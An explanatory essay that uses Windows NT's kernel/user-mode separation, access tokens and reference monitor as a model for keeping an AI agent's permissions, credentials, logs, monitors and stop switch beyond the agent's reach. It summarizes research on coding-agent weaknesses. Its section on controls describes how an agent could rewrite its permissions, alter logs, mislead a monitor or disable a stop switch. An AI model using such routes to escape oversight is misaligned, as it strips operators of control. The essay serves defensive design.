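# Windows NT's kernel and user modes as a model for keeping an AI agent's controls out of its reach

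## Privilege levels, kernels and AI agents: the basic ideas

An operating system is the software that starts a computer's other programs, divides memory and disk space among them, and decides which files each may open. It also has to protect itself from those programs. Windows NT is the line of Microsoft operating systems that includes every current version of Windows. In Windows NT, a game or a word processor cannot rewrite the core of the system, called the kernel, because the processor blocks the attempt.

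An AI agent is a language model that chooses and runs tools in a loop to reach a goal, such as repairing a fault in a company's code. People govern agents with a list of permitted actions, passwords and keys, a log, a monitor, and a way to stop the agent. These controls are often on the same computer as the agent, in files that its commands could open. Can they be kept where the agent cannot change them, as Windows keeps its kernel where ordinary programs cannot change it? The answer depends on what Windows protects and how, starting with the processor.

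### What the processor enforces

A privilege level is a number the processor keeps for the code it is currently running. Intel, which designed the x86 processors used in most PCs, defines four levels, from 0 to 3, where a higher number means less privilege. The levels are also called rings because diagrams show them as concentric circles. Windows NT uses only two levels, partly because some other processors it once ran on had only two. It uses 0 and 3, as Intel advises for systems that need only two. Ring 0 is kernel mode, in which code can use all instructions and all mapped memory. Ring 3 is user mode, the restricted mode in which applications run.

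The processor stores the number in two bits, and a program cannot directly write a zero there. Many But Finite's *CPU Rings, Privilege, and Protection*, a developer's essay on x86 chips, explains that the processor maintains those bits itself and changes them only when execution passes from one piece of code to another by an approved route. For a program in ring 3 that needs something from ring 0, that route is a system call, a request to the kernel through a fixed entry point.

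The level restricts which memory a program can use and which instructions it can run. Memory is divided into blocks called pages, and the table that describes them has a flag for each page that can block access from ring 3. The kernel keeps its own code and records on pages with that flag set. Intel lists sixteen privileged instructions, which the processor executes only at level 0, although the kernel can open two of them to everyone. The simplest example, from the UMBC course note *Lecture 11 Privileged instructions*, is the instruction that halts the processor. If any user could issue it, any user could stop every program on the machine. Other privileged instructions load the registers that hold the location of the page tables or of the routines that handle errors.

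Neither restriction would protect much without the other. A program that could load the page-table register could swap in a table with no forbidden pages, and one that could write to the kernel's memory could replace the code that runs in ring 0.

Suppose a program in ring 3 tries to execute a halt instruction. The processor checks the current level, finds that it is 3, and raises a general-protection exception instead of halting. This interrupts the program and makes the processor jump to a routine the kernel set up in advance. Windows calls this error "privileged instruction", which Microsoft's *Hardware Exceptions* defines as executing an instruction that the current machine mode does not allow. Unless the program has its own code for handling the error, Windows ends the program, and other programs keep running. The processor raises the exception whatever the program's purpose and however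 many times it tries.

### Processes, tokens and boundaries

The kernel is the part of the operating system that runs in ring 0 and does what user code cannot do by itself, such as opening a file, sending data over the network or obtaining more memory. When someone saves a letter, for example, the word processor calls the kernel to write it to disk.

A process is a running program and its own private memory. A browser and a spreadsheet are separate processes, so the spreadsheet keeps running when the browser crashes. But all code in kernel mode shares a single address space, according to Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode*, so a faulty driver (software that operates a device such as a printer) can corrupt the system's data or crash the whole computer.

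An access token is a Windows object that identifies the user a process is acting for, the groups that user belongs to, and any special privileges. Microsoft's *Access tokens* explains that Windows creates a token when a user logs on and gives a copy to every process run for that user. On a shared family computer, Alice's photo editor has a copy of Alice's token. If the editor tries to open her brother's private folder, Windows checks the token against the folder's permissions and denies access. An AI agent that Alice starts also gets a copy of her token, so it can open whatever she can unless someone has restricted its access.

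The token is separate from the ring. An administrator's programs run in ring 3, just as a guest's do, but the kernel carries out more requests for the administrator's programs.

A security boundary separates code or data with different levels of trust, and the vendor commits to treating any violation of it as a flaw. In its criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to fix, Microsoft calls the separation between kernel mode and user mode a "classic and straightforward" case. The separation between two users is also a security boundary. If Alice found a way into her brother's folder without authorization, Microsoft would treat it as a flaw and, if it were serious enough, aim to issue a fix. By default, anything Microsoft has not named as a boundary is not one, even if it looks like a barrier.

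The last of these terms is the trusted computing base (TCB), meaning all the parts that must work correctly for the protection to hold. The glossary definition from NIST, the US standards agency, includes hardware, firmware and software. People can belong to it too, just as the security of a locked flat depends on everyone who has a key. Microsoft counts administrators as part of the Windows TCB because they can switch off security features or remove updates. It therefore does not treat the line between an administrator's processes and the kernel as a security boundary. An agent running with full administrator rights is in ring 3 but also inside the TCB, so its ring number alone would be a badly misleading guide to what it could do.

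### Anderson's criteria

The standard test for a protection mechanism is older than Windows. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. A panel of specialists studied the problem, assuming that a hostile user might use a legitimate account to subvert the operating system from inside. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's answer, the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The list can be drawn as a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted actions in the cells.

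Anderson required three things of whatever carries out the checks:

- It must be tamper-proof. If the program under inspection can alter the inspector, the inspector's approval is worth nothing.
- It must always be invoked. A check that covers the front door does nothing about the window. Anderson added a corollary: any program that escapes the checks becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards.
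- It must be verifiable, which for Anderson meant small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Everything rests on this one mechanism, so its owners need grounds for believing that it works in every case.

The last requirement is the most demanding, and Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, put it more strongly still: the mechanism must be capable of being proved correct. Trying to break it is no substitute. The Air Force already had "tiger teams" who attacked systems to find their flaws, but Anderson pointed out that a team that fails to get in has only established that the state of the system's security is unknown. (No known team had failed.)

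Anderson also applied the criteria to a Honeywell computer running an operating system called GCOS III. Its hardware resembled a reference monitor in that it kept each user's program within its own area of memory. But the memory check was not always invoked, because programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the check suspended. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have saved the design, because it was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too big to verify, and attackers had broken into it several times.

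The processor makes the Windows kernel hard to tamper with from ring 3 and hard to bypass. But the kernel and most of its drivers form one large body of code with nothing isolating one part from another, so a mistake anywhere in it can affect the rest. As a model for governing agents, Windows is therefore strong on the first two criteria and weak on the third.

### The agent loop

A language model cannot do anything to a computer by itself. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (fragments of text) and returns a probability for each possible next token, with no side effects. The model becomes an agent when it is connected to a harness, the ordinary software that carries out its requests.

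1. The harness sends the model its standing instructions, the programmer's question and a description of the available tools.
2. The model emits a tool call, a structured request for an action, in this case a command to run the test.
3. The harness may compare the request with its permission rules or ask the programmer to approve it. Then it executes the command.
4. The harness adds the command's output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which emits its next tool call.

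The loop goes round until the model answers without requesting a tool, or something stops it.

So the model is already in the position of a program in ring 3, since it can only request actions. But the harness that handles those requests is an ordinary program carrying the user's token, and by default the commands it executes have the user's full authority. The setting also differs from Anderson's, whose scheme assumed that the system always knew for certain which user it was serving. In the loop, the standing instructions, the user's request, tool output and file contents all reach the model as text, and any of them may give rise to a tool call. As Li and colleagues stress, the model cannot tell them apart.

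### The controls worth protecting

The privileged controls of an agent are its permission settings, credentials, logs, monitors and stop switch. If the agent can write to one of them, the consequences depend on which one it is. Li and colleagues tested three widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, and found weaknesses in several of these controls. Their experiments tested whether a barrier holds but did not measure how often an attack on it succeeds.

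Permission settings determine which tool calls the harness executes, refuses or refers to a person. An agent that can edit them can grant itself any permission it lacks, and its calls then pass every check because the settings allow them. This is probably the worst control to lose, because the others tend to be lost with it. Even untouched settings help only if every route to an action is checked against them, leaving no equivalent of Anderson's unguarded window. Li and colleagues found access checks inside individual tools, so the shell, the program that runs typed commands, could still perform a file write that the file tool had refused.

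Credentials are the passwords and keys an agent uses to act on other services. With write access to them, an agent could replace a key that has limited permissions with one that has broad permissions, or register a new key that still works after its task ends. Read access is nearly as dangerous, because a copied key works from anywhere and no control on the original machine can take it back.

If the agent can alter its logs, nobody can rely on them to reconstruct what it did. This is true even if the agent never changes a line, because an investigator can't tell whether it has. Logs can also affect what the agent does later. All three coding agents save a transcript so that a session can be resumed, and all three accepted a forged entry in it as a message from the user.

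A monitor is software, often a second language model, that examines the agent's actions and blocks or reports the bad ones. An agent with write access could switch the monitor off or loosen its thresholds, but it might also get a bad action past the monitor without altering it. Li and colleagues found that one model-based permission monitor received text that the agent controlled. If that text is falsified, a monitor can make the wrong decision even when it is working correctly.

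The stop switch is for when everything else has failed, so an agent that can disable it can remove the last remedy. A simple fault can have much the same effect. In the tests, the identifier for a background task referred to a wrapper around the running process rather than to the process itself, so the harness could report a stop while the process kept running, and the user would believe it had ended.

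### Real kernels and kernels by analogy

People who apply the language of rings to agents mean one of two things by it, and they are not always clear which.

The literal use involves a real kernel. When the harness executes a command, the operating system starts a process in ring 3 with an access token, and the kernel blocks whatever the token does not permit. A sandbox restricts the process further. It is an environment in which the operating system or a virtual machine limits what a process and its descendants can do. These limits apply regardless of why the model attempted an action or who persuaded it to.

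The kernel protects itself, and it protects Alice's brother's files from Alice's agent. But it doesn't protect the agent's permission file if that file belongs to Alice, because the agent is acting as Alice. Putting a sandbox around the whole agent, including its harness and settings, protects the rest of the computer but leaves the settings within the agent's reach. To protect the controls from the agent, someone has to move them across a boundary that the kernel enforces, for instance to a different user account, outside the sandbox, or to another machine.

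When used as an analogy, "kernel" means a layer of software between agents and resources. Li and colleagues cite AIOS, a system whose "kernel" schedules resources for agent applications. Their own title is also an analogy, one of several published mappings of agents onto operating systems. Claude Code runs in the processor's ring 3 like any other program, but they use "ring 0" to describe an agent that has all of its user's authority and no internal division of privilege.

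The analogy is sound, but a layer's protection depends on where it runs and whether the agent can bypass it, not on whether it is called a kernel. Li and colleagues argue that a rule written into the model's instructions meets none of Anderson's criteria. A separate process that runs under its own account and handles every tool call is a much better candidate, because the operating system's kernel can stop the agent from tampering with it or going around it. Verifying the layer is harder. It may be possible to prove that a short list of fixed rules is correct, but if the layer uses a language model to make its decisions, nobody yet knows how to prove that they will be right in every case.

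## Why Windows NT uses two privilege levels and how a request crosses them

The first version of Windows, in 1985, already had a component named KERNEL, but the 8086 processor had no privilege levels, so only convention kept programs out of the operating system's memory. Raymond Chen, a longtime Windows developer, gives the history in Microsoft's *Why is kernel32.dll running in user mode and not kernel mode* (2023). Intel's 80286 introduced the four rings, but 16-bit Windows still ran KERNEL at the same level as the programs that used it. In Windows 3.x, according to ITPro Today's *Windows NT Architecture, Part 1*, any program could overwrite memory belonging to another program or to Windows itself.

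Windows still has a file named kernel32.dll, but despite its name, the file runs in ring 3 and passes requests for memory and files to code in ring 0. From its first release in 1993, Windows NT added a barrier, enforced by the processor, between applications and the operating system's own memory.

### Four rings on the chip, two in the system

Windows NT uses only two of the four x86 rings because Microsoft did not want to tie the system to x86. HPI's lecture slides, *Win Structuring*, point out that no processor architecture was dominant when Microsoft designed NT. Custer's *Inside Windows NT* (1993), an account of the first release, lists portability among five design goals and describes versions for Intel's 486 and the quite different MIPS R4000. Later versions also ran on PowerPC and Alpha, according to O'Reilly's *Windows Kernel Mode and User Mode*.

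Chen explains that most processors other than Intel's had only two privilege levels, and a portable system can't depend on a feature that most of its target machines lack. Chen was writing thirty years after the decision, but Roman gave the same reason in *Windows Architecture* in 2000, and it fits the design goals Custer recorded at the time.

A system written for two privilege levels can run on a chip with four by leaving the middle two unused, which Intel's 80386 manual expressly allows in its chapter *Protection*. However, a system that relied on four levels would need a redesign before it could run on a chip with two.

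Some chips have the two modes built in. The Motorola 68000, for example, has a flag in a status register that shows whether the processor is in user mode or supervisor mode. Gulbrandsen (2004), in *How Do Windows NT System Calls REALLY Work?*, stresses that x86 has no such flag. On an Intel machine, Windows programmers use "kernel mode" to mean running at privilege level 0.

An operating system with more than two privilege levels can give unlimited power to less of its code, because the hardware can confine each layer to what it needs. Custer cites VAX/VMS, from Digital Equipment Corporation, and Multics, a 1960s time-sharing system with eight rings, as examples. Microsoft's team had first-hand experience of such designs. Darryl Havens, who designed NT's input/output system, had worked on VAX/VMS and borrowed from it.

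OS/2, the operating system that IBM and Microsoft developed together in the 1980s, used three of Intel's four rings. Its own privileged code ran in ring 0 and most application code ran in ring 3, but an application could mark some of its code to run in ring 2, where it could access the machine's input and output ports directly. NT did not use ring 2, so it could run many OS/2 programs but not those that accessed hardware this way.

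Ring 1 was meant for device drivers, to give them more access than an application but less than full control of the machine. Chen did not know of any operating system that had used it that way, though a reader replied that QNX, a system for embedded devices, does. NT runs its drivers in ring 0 with the kernel.

### A page flag with two values

Even on Intel hardware, the middle rings would have helped NT less than one might expect, because only one of the x86 processor's two memory protection mechanisms distinguishes four privilege levels.

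Intel processors can protect memory by segment or by page. The older method uses segments, which are stretches of memory, each with a starting address, a length and a privilege level from 0 to 3. Paging distinguishes only two levels, because the user/supervisor flag that can close a page to level 3 is a single bit in the page-table entry. Code at level 0, 1 or 2 counts as supervisor and can reach every page, while code at level 3 counts as user and can reach only user pages (Intel, 2023).

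| Ring | Counts as | Can reach supervisor pages | Can load the page-table register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Supervisor | Yes | Yes |
| 1 and 2 | Supervisor | Yes | No |
| 3 | User | No | No |

If Microsoft had put NT's drivers in ring 1, they could not have executed the most sensitive instructions. But they could still have overwritten the page tables and the kernel's code, because both are on supervisor pages, which ring 1 code can write to. Ring 1 would have caught some accidents, such as a stray privileged instruction, but it would not have stopped a hostile driver or one that wrote to the wrong address.

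Segments could restore the difference. The processor checks the segment before the page, and if the segment check fails, access is blocked even when the page would allow it. An operating system could therefore give ring 1 a segment that ends before the kernel begins. But modern kernels use a flat memory layout, in which every segment starts at address zero and covers the whole address space, and Many But Finite concludes that segment protection then hardly matters. NT's designers also assumed flat 32-bit addresses, so that the system would be easy to move between chips. In 64-bit mode, Intel processors treat a code segment as starting at zero and ignore its length, so protection depends on the page flag.

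Pages have a second flag, which marks them as read-only or writable. This flag does not reliably restrain the kernel either, because it applies to supervisor code only when a certain bit in a control register is on, and code in ring 0 can turn that bit off. So the hardware separates ring 3 from the other rings, but gives NT no protection within those other rings.

### Finer degrees of trust

A real system needs more levels of trust than the two privilege levels provide. The program that checks passwords deserves more trust than a game, but it does not need to control the processor. NT runs both in ring 3, as separate processes with different access tokens.

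Custer calls these processes protected subsystems. One of them, the security subsystem, keeps the database of user accounts, passwords and privileges, checks each logon, and makes the access token for the user's first process. It runs in user mode. Ordinary programs can't read its memory and communicate with it through messages that the kernel delivers. Another subsystem provides the functions that Windows programs call. In the first release, it had a powerful token that let it create threads and allocate memory inside the programs it served, which an ordinary program normally can't do to another program.

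The separation Microsoft gave the Windows component that handles users' passwords is probably a closer precedent for an agent's controls than ring 0. A permission checker or a log writer needs that kind of separation, but it doesn't need privileged instructions.

The arrangement also limits the damage from mistakes. A subsystem can fail without corrupting the kernel, and Windows may be able to restart it. Microsoft gave up some of this benefit in Windows NT 4.0 by moving part of the Windows subsystem into kernel mode, including the code that displays windows, draws graphics and handles the keyboard and mouse. The move made graphics faster, but it also meant that a fault in drawing code could affect the whole system.

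### From the program to the kernel

Programs routinely cross from ring 3 to ring 0. Roman notes that some spend more time in kernel mode than in user mode because they keep requesting files and graphics. As an example, suppose Alice starts a word processor and opens her CV to read it. Most of the sequence that follows comes from Custer's account of the first release, which is still accurate in outline.

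The word processor first calls a library function. If the program is written in C, this may be fopen, which takes the file's name and the kind of access needed, here read access. fopen calls CreateFile, a Windows function, which calls a short routine in a file named ntdll.dll. Slides from Microsoft (2008) show that such routines are wrappers around the system-call instruction. All of this code runs in ring 3, in the word processor's own memory. The program could alter it or skip it, so Windows can't rely on it for protection.

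To enter the kernel, early versions of NT used a software trap with the hexadecimal number 2E, according to the University of Miami's *System Calls and Traps*. Intel later added a faster instruction, sysenter, which can switch to ring 0 but not to ring 1 or ring 2.

The instruction raises the privilege level and moves execution to a new address in one step. This is safe because the program cannot choose the address. The program supplies only the number of the service it wants and some arguments. The processor reads the address from a location that only ring 0 can write, which the kernel filled in when the machine started. The kernel's code at that address looks up the service number in a table and runs the matching routine, or returns an error if the number is outside the table.

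A thread is a sequence of instructions that the processor is working through, and a process may have several. Custer remarks that letting a user's thread run privileged code is ordinarily "anathema to an operating system". Windows NT can allow it because the thread runs only the kernel's instructions while in ring 0 and returns to ring 3 before running any more of the program's.

The thread that makes the call also runs the kernel code that handles it, rather than passing the request to a separate kernel process. It still belongs to Alice's process and therefore still has her token. Each thread has two stacks, the areas where running code keeps its temporary data, and it switches to the second one in kernel mode. If the kernel used the program's stack, another thread in the word processor could alter the kernel's working data while the kernel was using it.

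### Checking what the caller sent

The kernel also records which mode the call came from. Drivers and other parts of the kernel use many of the same services as ordinary programs, and a service should check arguments from a word processor more carefully than arguments from a driver. The record also affects how errors are handled. Teaching slides from Microsoft show that when an error occurs in user mode, the kernel passes it to a debugger or back to the program. If an error in kernel mode goes unhandled, Windows deliberately stops the whole machine, because the fault is in code that everything else depends on.

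Before the service does any work, the kernel checks the arguments. Some of them are pointers, which are memory addresses where the kernel should read data or write a result. A program like the word processor can't write to the kernel's memory itself, but if the kernel didn't check these addresses, the program could request a harmless service and have the kernel write the result over its own records.

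Intel works through a version of this problem for segments. An application that can't open a privileged segment passes a reference to the operating system, which can open it. Intel's remedy is to mark the reference with the caller's privilege level, so that the processor tests the access as if the application were making it. But the application writes the reference and could mark it as level 0. The operating system therefore has to correct the mark itself, using an instruction Intel provides, so that the request carries the application's actual privilege level regardless of what the application wrote.

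Because NT uses flat memory, it has to check pointers in software. In the first release, every process had four gigabytes of address space, with the lower half for the program and the upper half for the system. NT could test a pointer simply by checking that the whole area it referred to lay in the lower half.

The kernel must also copy any argument it will check and then use. All threads in a process share the same memory, so if the kernel checked the file name where the program had left it, a second thread could change the name after the check and before the kernel opened the file. The kernel can rely on its own copy because no thread in ring 3 can access it.

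### From the name to the handle

NT treats files, processes, areas of shared memory and most other resources as objects, and a component called the object manager finds them by name. In Custer's example, \Device\Floppy0\docs\resume.doc, the object manager follows the name as far as Floppy0, which stands for a disk drive. It has no information about the disk's contents, so it passes the rest of the name to the input/output system. It handles the name of a file on a hard disk the same way.

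The input/output manager creates a request packet, a record that describes one operation, and passes it to the driver for the file system on that disk. The file system driver works out where the file is and may call a second driver to operate the disk. Both drivers run in kernel mode.

Windows can now decide whether Alice may have the file by comparing her token with the file's access control list. Every protected object has such a list, and NTFS, the file system Microsoft created for NT, stores a file's list on the disk with the file. The older FAT format has no access control lists, so on a FAT disk Windows has nothing to compare with Alice's token.

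The security reference monitor, the component of NT's kernel-mode code that enforces access rules, checks the token and the kind of access the program requested against the list. Its name is Anderson's term. Suppose the list on the CV has two entries. The first allows Alice to read and write, and the second allows a group named Family to read. If Alice's word processor requests read access, the first entry matches and the monitor approves. If her brother's program requests write access, the second entry matches his group but allows only reading, so the monitor reaches the end of the list without finding permission and refuses.

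The order of the entries can decide the result. In Custer's example, the first entry allows a user a certain kind of access, and the third denies it to a group the user belongs to. The monitor stops at the first entry and grants the request. Windows normally puts denials at the top of the list to avoid this.

An access control list can also specify auditing. If someone tries to change an audited file, the security system logs the attempt with the user's identity. The program that made the attempt doesn't write the log entry, so it can't leave it out.

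Once the monitor approves the request, the object manager adds an entry to a table it keeps for the process. The entry points to the open file and records the rights the monitor granted, in this case the right to read. The thread then returns to ring 3, and the word processor receives a handle, which is the entry's position in the table.

A handle is a number that the kernel looks up in the process's own table. Code in ring 3 can't modify that table directly, so a program gains no new access by making up a number. The number that stands for Alice's CV in the word processor may stand for something else in the browser, or for nothing. To read the file, the word processor makes another system call and supplies the handle. The object manager checks that the table entry includes the right to read and allows the request. If the program tries to write with the same handle, the call fails because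 it didn't request write access when it opened the file, even though Alice's token would have allowed it.

### An attempt to write to the kernel's memory

Suppose instead that a bug makes the word processor try to store a number at an address in the system's half of memory. The program makes no system call, and no kernel code checks the attempt beforehand.

To carry out the instruction, the processor must translate the address using a page-table entry, which contains the user/supervisor flag. Because the flag marks a supervisor page and the current level is 3, the processor abandons the write before any of it reaches memory. It then raises an exception called a page fault, which switches the processor to ring 0 and starts a routine that the kernel has chosen.

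Page faults also occur in normal operation. Windows moves pages to disk when memory is short, and a program that touches one of them causes the same exception. The kernel then fetches the page, the processor runs the instruction again, and the program continues. Here, though, the kernel finds that the program was not allowed to access the page, so it treats the fault as an access violation.

According to Custer, the kernel offers the exception first to a debugger, if one is attached, and then to the program's own error-handling code. If neither handles it, the kernel tries the debugger again and then the subsystem the program runs under. If the exception is still unhandled, the kernel ends the process.

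A program can therefore survive an access violation. Custer gives the example of a C function that measures the length of a string, catches the exception if the address is bad, and returns the length it had reached. The program still gains nothing against the kernel, because the forbidden write never took place. But Windows does not penalize the program for trying, and one with a suitable handler can then try another address.

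### Which checks happen when

The processor checks every memory access a program makes, using tables that the kernel writes and keeps programs from changing. It does this while translating the address, and Intel states that the check adds no time. The kernel's code does not run for an access unless the access causes a fault. A program may access memory millions of times between one system call and the next, so having the kernel check each access itself would be far too slow.

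For files, Windows NT fully compares the program's access token with the file's access control list only when the program opens the file. It then stores the granted rights with the handle.

| Action | What checks it | How often | What it consults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing memory | Processor | Every access | Page tables written by the kernel |
| Opening a file | Security reference monitor | Once for each opening | Token and access control list |
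| Using an open file | Object manager | Every call | Rights recorded with the handle |

Custer says NT checks files this way for speed. An access list may be long, and a busy program may use the same handle thousands of times. The drawback is that the security system can't take back a right once it has granted it. If Alice removes her brother from a shared file's access list while he has the file open, his program can keep using it until it closes the handle. NT's developers considered this and decided that fast checks mattered more.

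Changes to memory permissions can also take effect late, but the kernel can end the delay. Processors keep copies of recently used page-table entries and may go on using an old copy after the kernel has changed the entry, so the kernel has to make every processor using the tables discard its old copies. Until they have all done so, a program may still be able to reach a page that the kernel has just closed to it. The only comparable step for handles is to close them, which Windows does for all of a process's handles when the process ends.

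A process can also get handles from other processes. It can inherit them from the process that started it, if their creator allowed that, or receive a duplicate from another process. The access rights come with the handle, so a process can use a file that its own token would not have allowed it to open.

If an operator tightens the permissions on a file while an agent is running, the change will block new attempts to open the file but won't affect handles the agent's processes already have. To be sure the new permissions apply, the operator has to end those processes and restart them.

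### Entry without a choice of code

The processor switches from ring 3 to ring 0 when the running program makes a system call, when the program causes an exception, or when a device such as a disk interrupts the processor. In all three cases, execution continues at an address that the kernel chose in advance. The design's main guarantee is that a program can cause code to run in ring 0 but can't decide what that code is.

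The guarantee holds only if the chosen code is correct and nobody has added hostile code to ring 0. Attackers have often found flaws in the chosen code. Roman points out that a programmer could reach protected resources by writing a fake device driver, although installing one normally takes administrator rights.

Custer makes the stronger claim that "no process can bypass NT security," because a process must open a handle before it can do anything to a file or other object, and opening a handle calls in the security system. For code in ring 3, this fairly describes Anderson's requirement that the check must always be invoked. The claim does not extend to code in ring 0. The kernel refers to objects by address instead of by handle, and Custer acknowledges that it then skips the access check because NT treats its kernel-mode code as trusted.

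This also limits what NT gained by gathering its checks in one place. Custer says the arrangement helps verification because reviewers know where to find the security-critical operations. That is an advantage over a system with scattered checks, but drivers share the kernel's memory, so a reviewer who had proved the monitor correct would still have to trust every driver.

The monitor checks only whether the access list gives the user the kind of access requested. It has no information about the purpose of the request. When the word processor saves an improved CV over the old one, it requests write access to a file that Alice may write, and the monitor grants it. If a bug makes the program save an empty page instead, the request is the same, so the monitor grants it again and the file system stores the empty page.

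NT's rules about who may see a file also don't depend on the purpose of the access. The first release aimed at a US Defense Department security class known as C2, which calls for discretionary access control, meaning that a file's owner decides who may use it. A stricter class, B2, adds rules that even the owner can't waive. For example, a person with top-secret clearance could not pass a top-secret file to someone with a lower clearance. Microsoft designed NT to allow a later move towards B2, but in the version Custer describes, a program acting for the owner could give others access to any of the owner's files.

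An agent that Alice starts runs with her permissions, as her word processor does. If a tool call tries to delete a folder of her photographs, Windows checks that Alice may delete it and then deletes it, whether she asked for the deletion, the model misunderstood her, or the model was following an instruction that a stranger had left in a document.

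## The case for treating the agent as untrusted user-mode code

Windows also refuses a request without evaluating the reason for it, so it can keep Alice's agent out of her brother's folder no matter why the agent tried to open it.

The main reason to treat an agent as user-mode code is that nobody can yet predict what a language model will do in every situation, and the ring model works without such predictions. It allows for code from unknown sources, some of it hostile, and puts the limits where that code cannot change them. Li and colleagues argue that agent developers instead treated the model as a cooperative component, so they built capabilities first and added protections late or not at all.

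This kind of boundary protects against several dangers at once. A filter that searches incoming text for hostile instructions may stop a prompt injection, but Jing (2026) points out in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* that an action can be dangerous even when every input was trustworthy. An agent with a legitimate task may still try to delete a protected file or reuse an old approval, and the filter won't catch this because the input contains no hostile instructions. A check on the action works in both cases, and would work equally well on a model that had learned bad goals in training.

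The boundary also stays in place when a company switches to a new model. The company has to test the new model's behaviour, but if the new agent runs under the same account, it still cannot open the files that the old one could not.

In *AgentKernel*, a design for an agent operating system, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) add that a reliable boundary makes the operator's question easier. Operators can ask whether they can stop an agent from going beyond a set limit, rather than whether they can trust it with an action. The answer depends on the software that enforces the limit, not on what the agent will do. Zou and colleagues conclude that stronger limits let people delegate more. For example, Alice might let an agent run any command in a sandbox that holds only a copy of her code, but want to approve each command it runs in her own account.

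All this depends on the enforcing software being correct and on every route to what it protects passing through it. To check whether an agent meets these conditions, we first have to decide which part of the agent is the kernel.

### Where the kernel goes

Three research groups published answers in 2026, and they disagree about what the model corresponds to.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, compare the model to an untrusted user, the runtime (their word for the harness and the software around it) to the kernel, and tools to system calls. They think making models resist prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) is infeasible for the foreseeable future. A well-run operating system stays secure even when a user falls for a fraudulent email, and they argue that an agent's protections must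 likewise hold even if an attacker has completely taken over the model.

The running example is a request to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The model calls a weather tool, reads the result and then calls a spreadsheet tool. If tool calls are treated as system calls, the runtime should check the arguments of each one and prevent anything the agent installs from replacing a trusted tool with another of the same name. Each tool should also have only the permissions it needs, so the weather tool could not read email.

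Windows would run the weather program and the spreadsheet as separate processes with private memory. An agent puts the results of both tools into one context, the text the model works from, so a hostile weather report could affect what the agent writes in the spreadsheet or does next. Pirch and colleagues suggest running each tool with a fresh context that contains only the data it needs. None of the four open-source agents they examined did this.

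An agent normally runs with Alice's token, which gives it the same access to her files that she has. Treating the agent as user-mode code therefore protects those files only if the model gets a separate account with fewer permissions.

Li and colleagues compare the model and its context to the processor, and the whole agent to an operating system. They count an agent as an operating system if it shares the computer's resources among several activities, gives access to them through a fixed interface, and keeps information between sessions. A modern coding agent meets all three conditions, unlike a plain chatbot, which meets none. By default, the coding agent runs with all of its user's authority, which they call running "at ring 0". On this view, a sandbox around the agent is only a partial remedy, because it doesn't protect the agent's notes, logs and subtasks from one another.

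This mapping is awkward because it puts the model in the processor's place. In Windows, the processor enforces the rings and everything else relies on it, but a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data. Li and colleagues sensibly conclude that the software around the model must not trust its output. That software then has no dependable hardware of its own beneath it, so the computer's real kernel has to protect it.

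Zou and colleagues place the model, the harness and the application's own code outside the trusted computing base. Their design adds a separate layer that controls the only routes to the model, the tools and stored data. Before a tool starts, this layer works out which files and network addresses the tool may use and installs the list in the operating system's kernel, so the same limits apply to any process the tool starts.

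The permitted actions are those that every party allows, written as an intersection of sets:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

Here S_dev is what the developer permits, S_ops what the operator permits, and S_ctx what the layer permits in the current context. Suppose the developer allows reading, writing and network access, the operator allows reading and writing, and the context allows reading and network access. Then the agent may only read. If one policy is too permissive, the agent still cannot do anything that either of the others forbids.

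| | Pirch and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is like | An untrusted user | The processor | Untrusted code |
| The harness is | The kernel | Part of an operating system with few protections | Untrusted code |
| Protection belongs in | The harness | The harness, outside the model | A separate layer beneath the harness |

The disagreement about the harness matters most in practice. Pirch and colleagues report that OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, had more than 100 catalogued vulnerabilities by spring 2026. A program with that record would be a poor choice for the kernel, which favours Zou and colleagues' placement.

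Zou and colleagues' own layer is still a design supported by argument, without a full test or a machine-checked proof. It fails if the agent keeps any other route to its tools or data, such as a leftover password. Its method of installing limits in the kernel is native to Linux and has limited support on Windows. Two of its checks use language models, which Zou and colleagues acknowledge are inside the trusted computing base. Attackers may be able to manipulate these two models as well, which is the reason the design excludes the agent's own model from the base.

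### An inventory of protections

Li and colleagues used their mapping to count the operating-system mechanisms that agents lack. They took 116 mechanisms, in 19 groups, from standard textbooks. Starting from textbooks instead of known attacks meant the list would include protections nobody had thought to look for in an agent. They then searched for a counterpart to each mechanism in the research literature and in the documentation and available source code of five agent systems.

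| Verdict | Meaning | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works much as in an operating system | Reading a file | 11 |
| Degraded | Exists, but depends on the model's compliance or on a check that another route avoids | A folder limit that applies to one tool only | 26 |
| Missing | No counterpart found | A memory limit for each task | 65 |
| Mutated | Exists, but works differently | A log that the agent can rewrite | 14 |

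Nine of the 116 also carry the label "novel", for features with no equivalent in an operating system.

Anderson's three criteria separate the first two verdicts. A mechanism that fails any of them, such as a rule in the model's instructions, counts as degraded. Li and colleagues consider "degraded" the most dangerous verdict, because the system looks protected.

Agents have adopted far more of an operating system's functions than of its defences. Of the 11 mechanisms that have the same structure in agents and operating systems, only four are protections, and all four act at the boundary between the agent and the computer, as a sandbox does. Agents lack other protections, including privilege levels, resource limits and logs that the agent cannot alter.

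The evidence behind the verdicts is uneven. Experiments on products cover 25 mechanisms. Published attacks, measurements or documentation support the verdicts on ten, including three of those 25. For the other 84, Li and colleagues relied on analysis alone, reasoning from an agent's documentation and design about where a limit would take effect.

The experiments changed two of the 25 verdicts, both from missing to degraded. Li and colleagues calculate that if the other 84 changed at the same rate, at least half of all mechanisms would still be missing. This is only a rough estimate, since they chose the 25 partly because documentation left the answer unclear.

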